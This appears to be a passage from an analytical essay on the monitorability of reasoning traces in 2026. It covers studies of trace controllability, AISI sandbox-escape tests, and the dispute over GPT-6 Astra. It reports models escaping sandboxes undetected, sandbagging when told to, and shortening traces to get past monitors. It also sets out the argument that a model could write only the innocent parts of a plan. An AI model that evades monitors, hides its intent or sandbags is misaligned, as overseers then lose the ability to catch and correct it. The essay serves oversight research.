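Even if a filter detected drift well, developers would find it harder to decide what to do with a flagged trace than with a flagged prompt. Garbled prompts are rare in normal use, and refusing one does little harm. But a model writes traces constantly as part of its work. If a filter flagged 1% of a million traces, people would have to either read 10,000 of them or discard them along with the work they belonged to. Perplexity is probably more useful for tracking a model's traces during training, where a steady rise would give developers a reason to look more closely.

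### How well can models control their traces?

A model could also keep its traces readable but leave out anything incriminating. Researchers call the ability to do this on request *controllability*. Low controllability is reassuring for overseers, because a model that can't change its reasoning when instructed to will probably also struggle to disguise it without being asked.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning trace, such as to avoid a certain word or write only in lower case. The frontier models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. Many wrote in the trace that they were failing to follow it, but continued anyway. Telling the models that someone was monitoring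 them raised these rates only slightly.

Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. One small open model, OLMo-3-7B, lost more than 90% of its controllability during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) gives a less reassuring explanation for the low scores. Two of the open models it studied start almost every trace with "Okay". Even when the instruction ruled this out, for example by requiring capital letters throughout, the models gave "Okay" a probability of at least 98%. Nearly all the failures on such tasks occurred at the first word, and once a trace had started correctly, the models could often continue that way. The low scores may therefore partly reflect this opening habit and be weaker evidence of what models could do without it.

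Van Deventer and colleagues also found that controllability isn't a single ability. Across 12 models, those that were good at one task that involved adding to a trace or changing its style were usually good at others of that kind (average rank correlation 0.61), but tended to be slightly worse at leaving things out (−0.29). Models that were better at adding or restyling text were mostly easier to monitor, while those better at leaving things out were sometimes harder. A single average can hide this difference, so the researchers recommend reporting omission separately.

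The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether language models can omit specified content from their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, its December 2026 report found that recent models do this better than earlier ones but still have difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and the report gives no figures for how often they omit content in normal use.

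OpenAI's November 2026 study of how models develop complicates the March result. It found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can training on text that other models wrote. Both findings may be right, since a small model trained only on mathematics may respond differently from a large one trained on many kinds of tasks. But developers can no longer assume that more reinforcement learning will make traces harder to manipulate.

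### What has weakened in 2026?

In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. They expected its foundations to erode unless developers and governments intervened. The December follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

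In September, AISI warned that its estimate of how much mathematics GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its working might be too high, because the model could have seen some of the test problems in training.

Watching actions has also become less reliable in some tests. AISI had models try to break out of a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of test runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated series of actions.

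Traces still revealed a good deal in these tests. In one test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning. Overseers know about these suspicions only because the models wrote them down. Traces could eventually become less informative if models that suspect an evaluation start to write less, as OpenAI has already found its agents do when told about a monitor.

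AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

OpenAI's November study measures monitorability indirectly, by how much a model can do without a reasoning trace and how well it can control one. Ordinary ways of improving models can increase both abilities. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but concludes that traces will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

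That view is more pessimistic than the one OpenAI took in December 2025, when its evaluations showed no material loss of monitorability over two large reinforcement learning runs. The earlier study tested monitors directly. The later one measures abilities that could let models evade monitors, but a model may have such an ability and rarely use it.

### The dispute over Astra

The argument became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose shorter traces revealed less than those of earlier models. *astra is hard to monitor*, a critical LessWrong post, cites the system card's finding that in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking hardly ever did (1.7%).

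OpenAI's tests also suggest that Astra sometimes uses this control to avoid detection. When Astra knew about a monitor and was attempting something harmful, it shortened its traces disproportionately and occasionally got past monitors that read only the trace. When told to secretly underperform on a test, it could do so without being caught. OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this unprompted.

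OpenAI's researchers nonetheless consider the risk limited. Tomek Korbak, who worked on these evaluations, attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence and rules out direct training on traces and changes in architecture as causes. The monitors OpenAI uses in practice read actions as well as reasoning, and Korbak says they still work reliably. OpenAI also gave Astra secret mathematics problems that it could solve only by writing out the steps, and a monitor looking for such problems always found them. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so any misbehaviour that escapes detection is probably limited to what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

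The LessWrong post disputes that last step. A person planning a revolution can keep a useful notebook even if the secret police read it, as long as it contains only things like train times. In the same way, a model could work out the innocent parts of a harmful plan in its trace and never write down the purpose. This argument seems logically sound to me, and a test in which the monitor knows to look for stray mathematics can't rule it out.

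The post also gives three reasons to doubt that intelligence explains the whole decline: it falls well below the previous trend, nobody predicted one so large, and it is concentrated in tests where the reasoning could be held against the model. OpenAI's later study partly supports both views. It links better base models to more reasoning without a trace, as Korbak's explanation would predict, but it also links control over traces to reinforcement learning and model-generated data, which developers choose and might be able to change.

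Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggested that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. But part of OpenAI's evidence that Astra is well behaved comes from reading its traces, and that evidence is weaker if the traces reveal less. OpenAI wrote that it would soon lose much of its confidence in its monitors if the decline continued, but the post argues that it should already have lost some.

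Hardly any of this concerns unreadable text.

| Finding | Unreadable text | Reasoning not written down | Reasoning deliberately shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: models solve harder mathematics without working | No | Yes | No |
| AISI: models can leave out specified content | No | Partly | Yes |
| AISI: more sandbox escapes go undetected | No; the monitor saw only actions | No | No |
| OpenAI's November study: better base models and some architectures | No | Yes | No |
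| OpenAI's November study: reinforcement learning and model-generated data | No | No | Yes |
| Astra: shorter traces in general | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Astra: even shorter traces when it misbehaves and knows about a monitor | No | Yes | Probably |
| Astra: describes workarounds as normal code | Slightly; the sentences are clear but misleading | No | Unclear |

A perfect translator for drifted language would therefore have done little to prevent the losses that overseers reported in 2026. Drift could still make those losses worse. A monitor that misreads one word in a 5,000-token trace has plenty of other evidence, but in a 50-token trace that word may be most of the evidence.

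### Should developers report readability and training on traces?

The 2025 position paper asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that it also asked them to evaluate monitorability and report the results, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote it. In the European Union, a code of practice calls for developers to file these results with the AI Office, but outside researchers may not be able to see them.

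Some reporting already happens voluntarily. In March 2026 OpenAI promised to include monitorability and controllability in its system cards, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking. A month later, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of their test data and their scoring code (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). Emmons and colleagues have published the full instructions for their legibility rater and recommend that developers run it before releasing a model.

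Outsiders often can't run these tests for developers. Guan and colleagues had to leave Gemini 2.5 and the Claude 4 models out of their comparison because users could see only summaries of the models' reasoning. Developers can run the tests themselves and publish the scores without releasing the raw traces, which competitors could use to train their own models.

One objection to publishing legibility scores is that developers could train for them directly, and models can learn to satisfy a rater without becoming more informative. Scores from different raters or settings are also hard to compare. R1's illegibility score, for example, almost halved when a different company ran the model. These problems are better reasons to publish the method and some randomly chosen traces along with the score than to publish nothing.

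The scores would be easier to interpret if developers disclosed what they trained a model on. Without that disclosure, a readable trace could mean that the model never drifted or that the developer trained it to write readably. A yes-or-no disclosure wouldn't be enough, because models can inherit a style from older models' traces, and graders can see traces by mistake.

OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning traces while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. An outside reviewer could reach that judgement only because OpenAI had published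 both the mistake and its analysis. Disclosure also exposed OpenAI to criticism that a competitor could have avoided by staying silent, which is a reason to apply the same rules to every company.

A ban on training models' reasoning traces would be harder to justify than a rule requiring developers to disclose such training. Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should train models to be monitorable, just as they train them to be helpful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in an issue brief that *process supervision*, which scores the steps of a model's reasoning, might improve safety even if it makes traces less reliable for monitoring.

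Requiring traces to be readable could also reduce performance. The loss was negligible in some experiments and large in others, such as the original prover-verifier game, where about half the gain in accuracy disappeared. Developers can sometimes use more computing power instead of accepting lower performance. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. They call the extra computation a *monitorability tax*. They trained only one model of each size, so the size of the tax is uncertain, and users would probably also have to wait longer for answers.

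In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that developers must not gain capability by making AI harder to scrutinize. The Frontier Model Forum is more flexible, suggesting that a developer might give up a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its traces much less legible, but adding that other considerations could outweigh the loss of legibility. If a developer makes such a change, publishing legibility scores and accuracy from before and after would let outsiders judge whether the trade was worthwhile.
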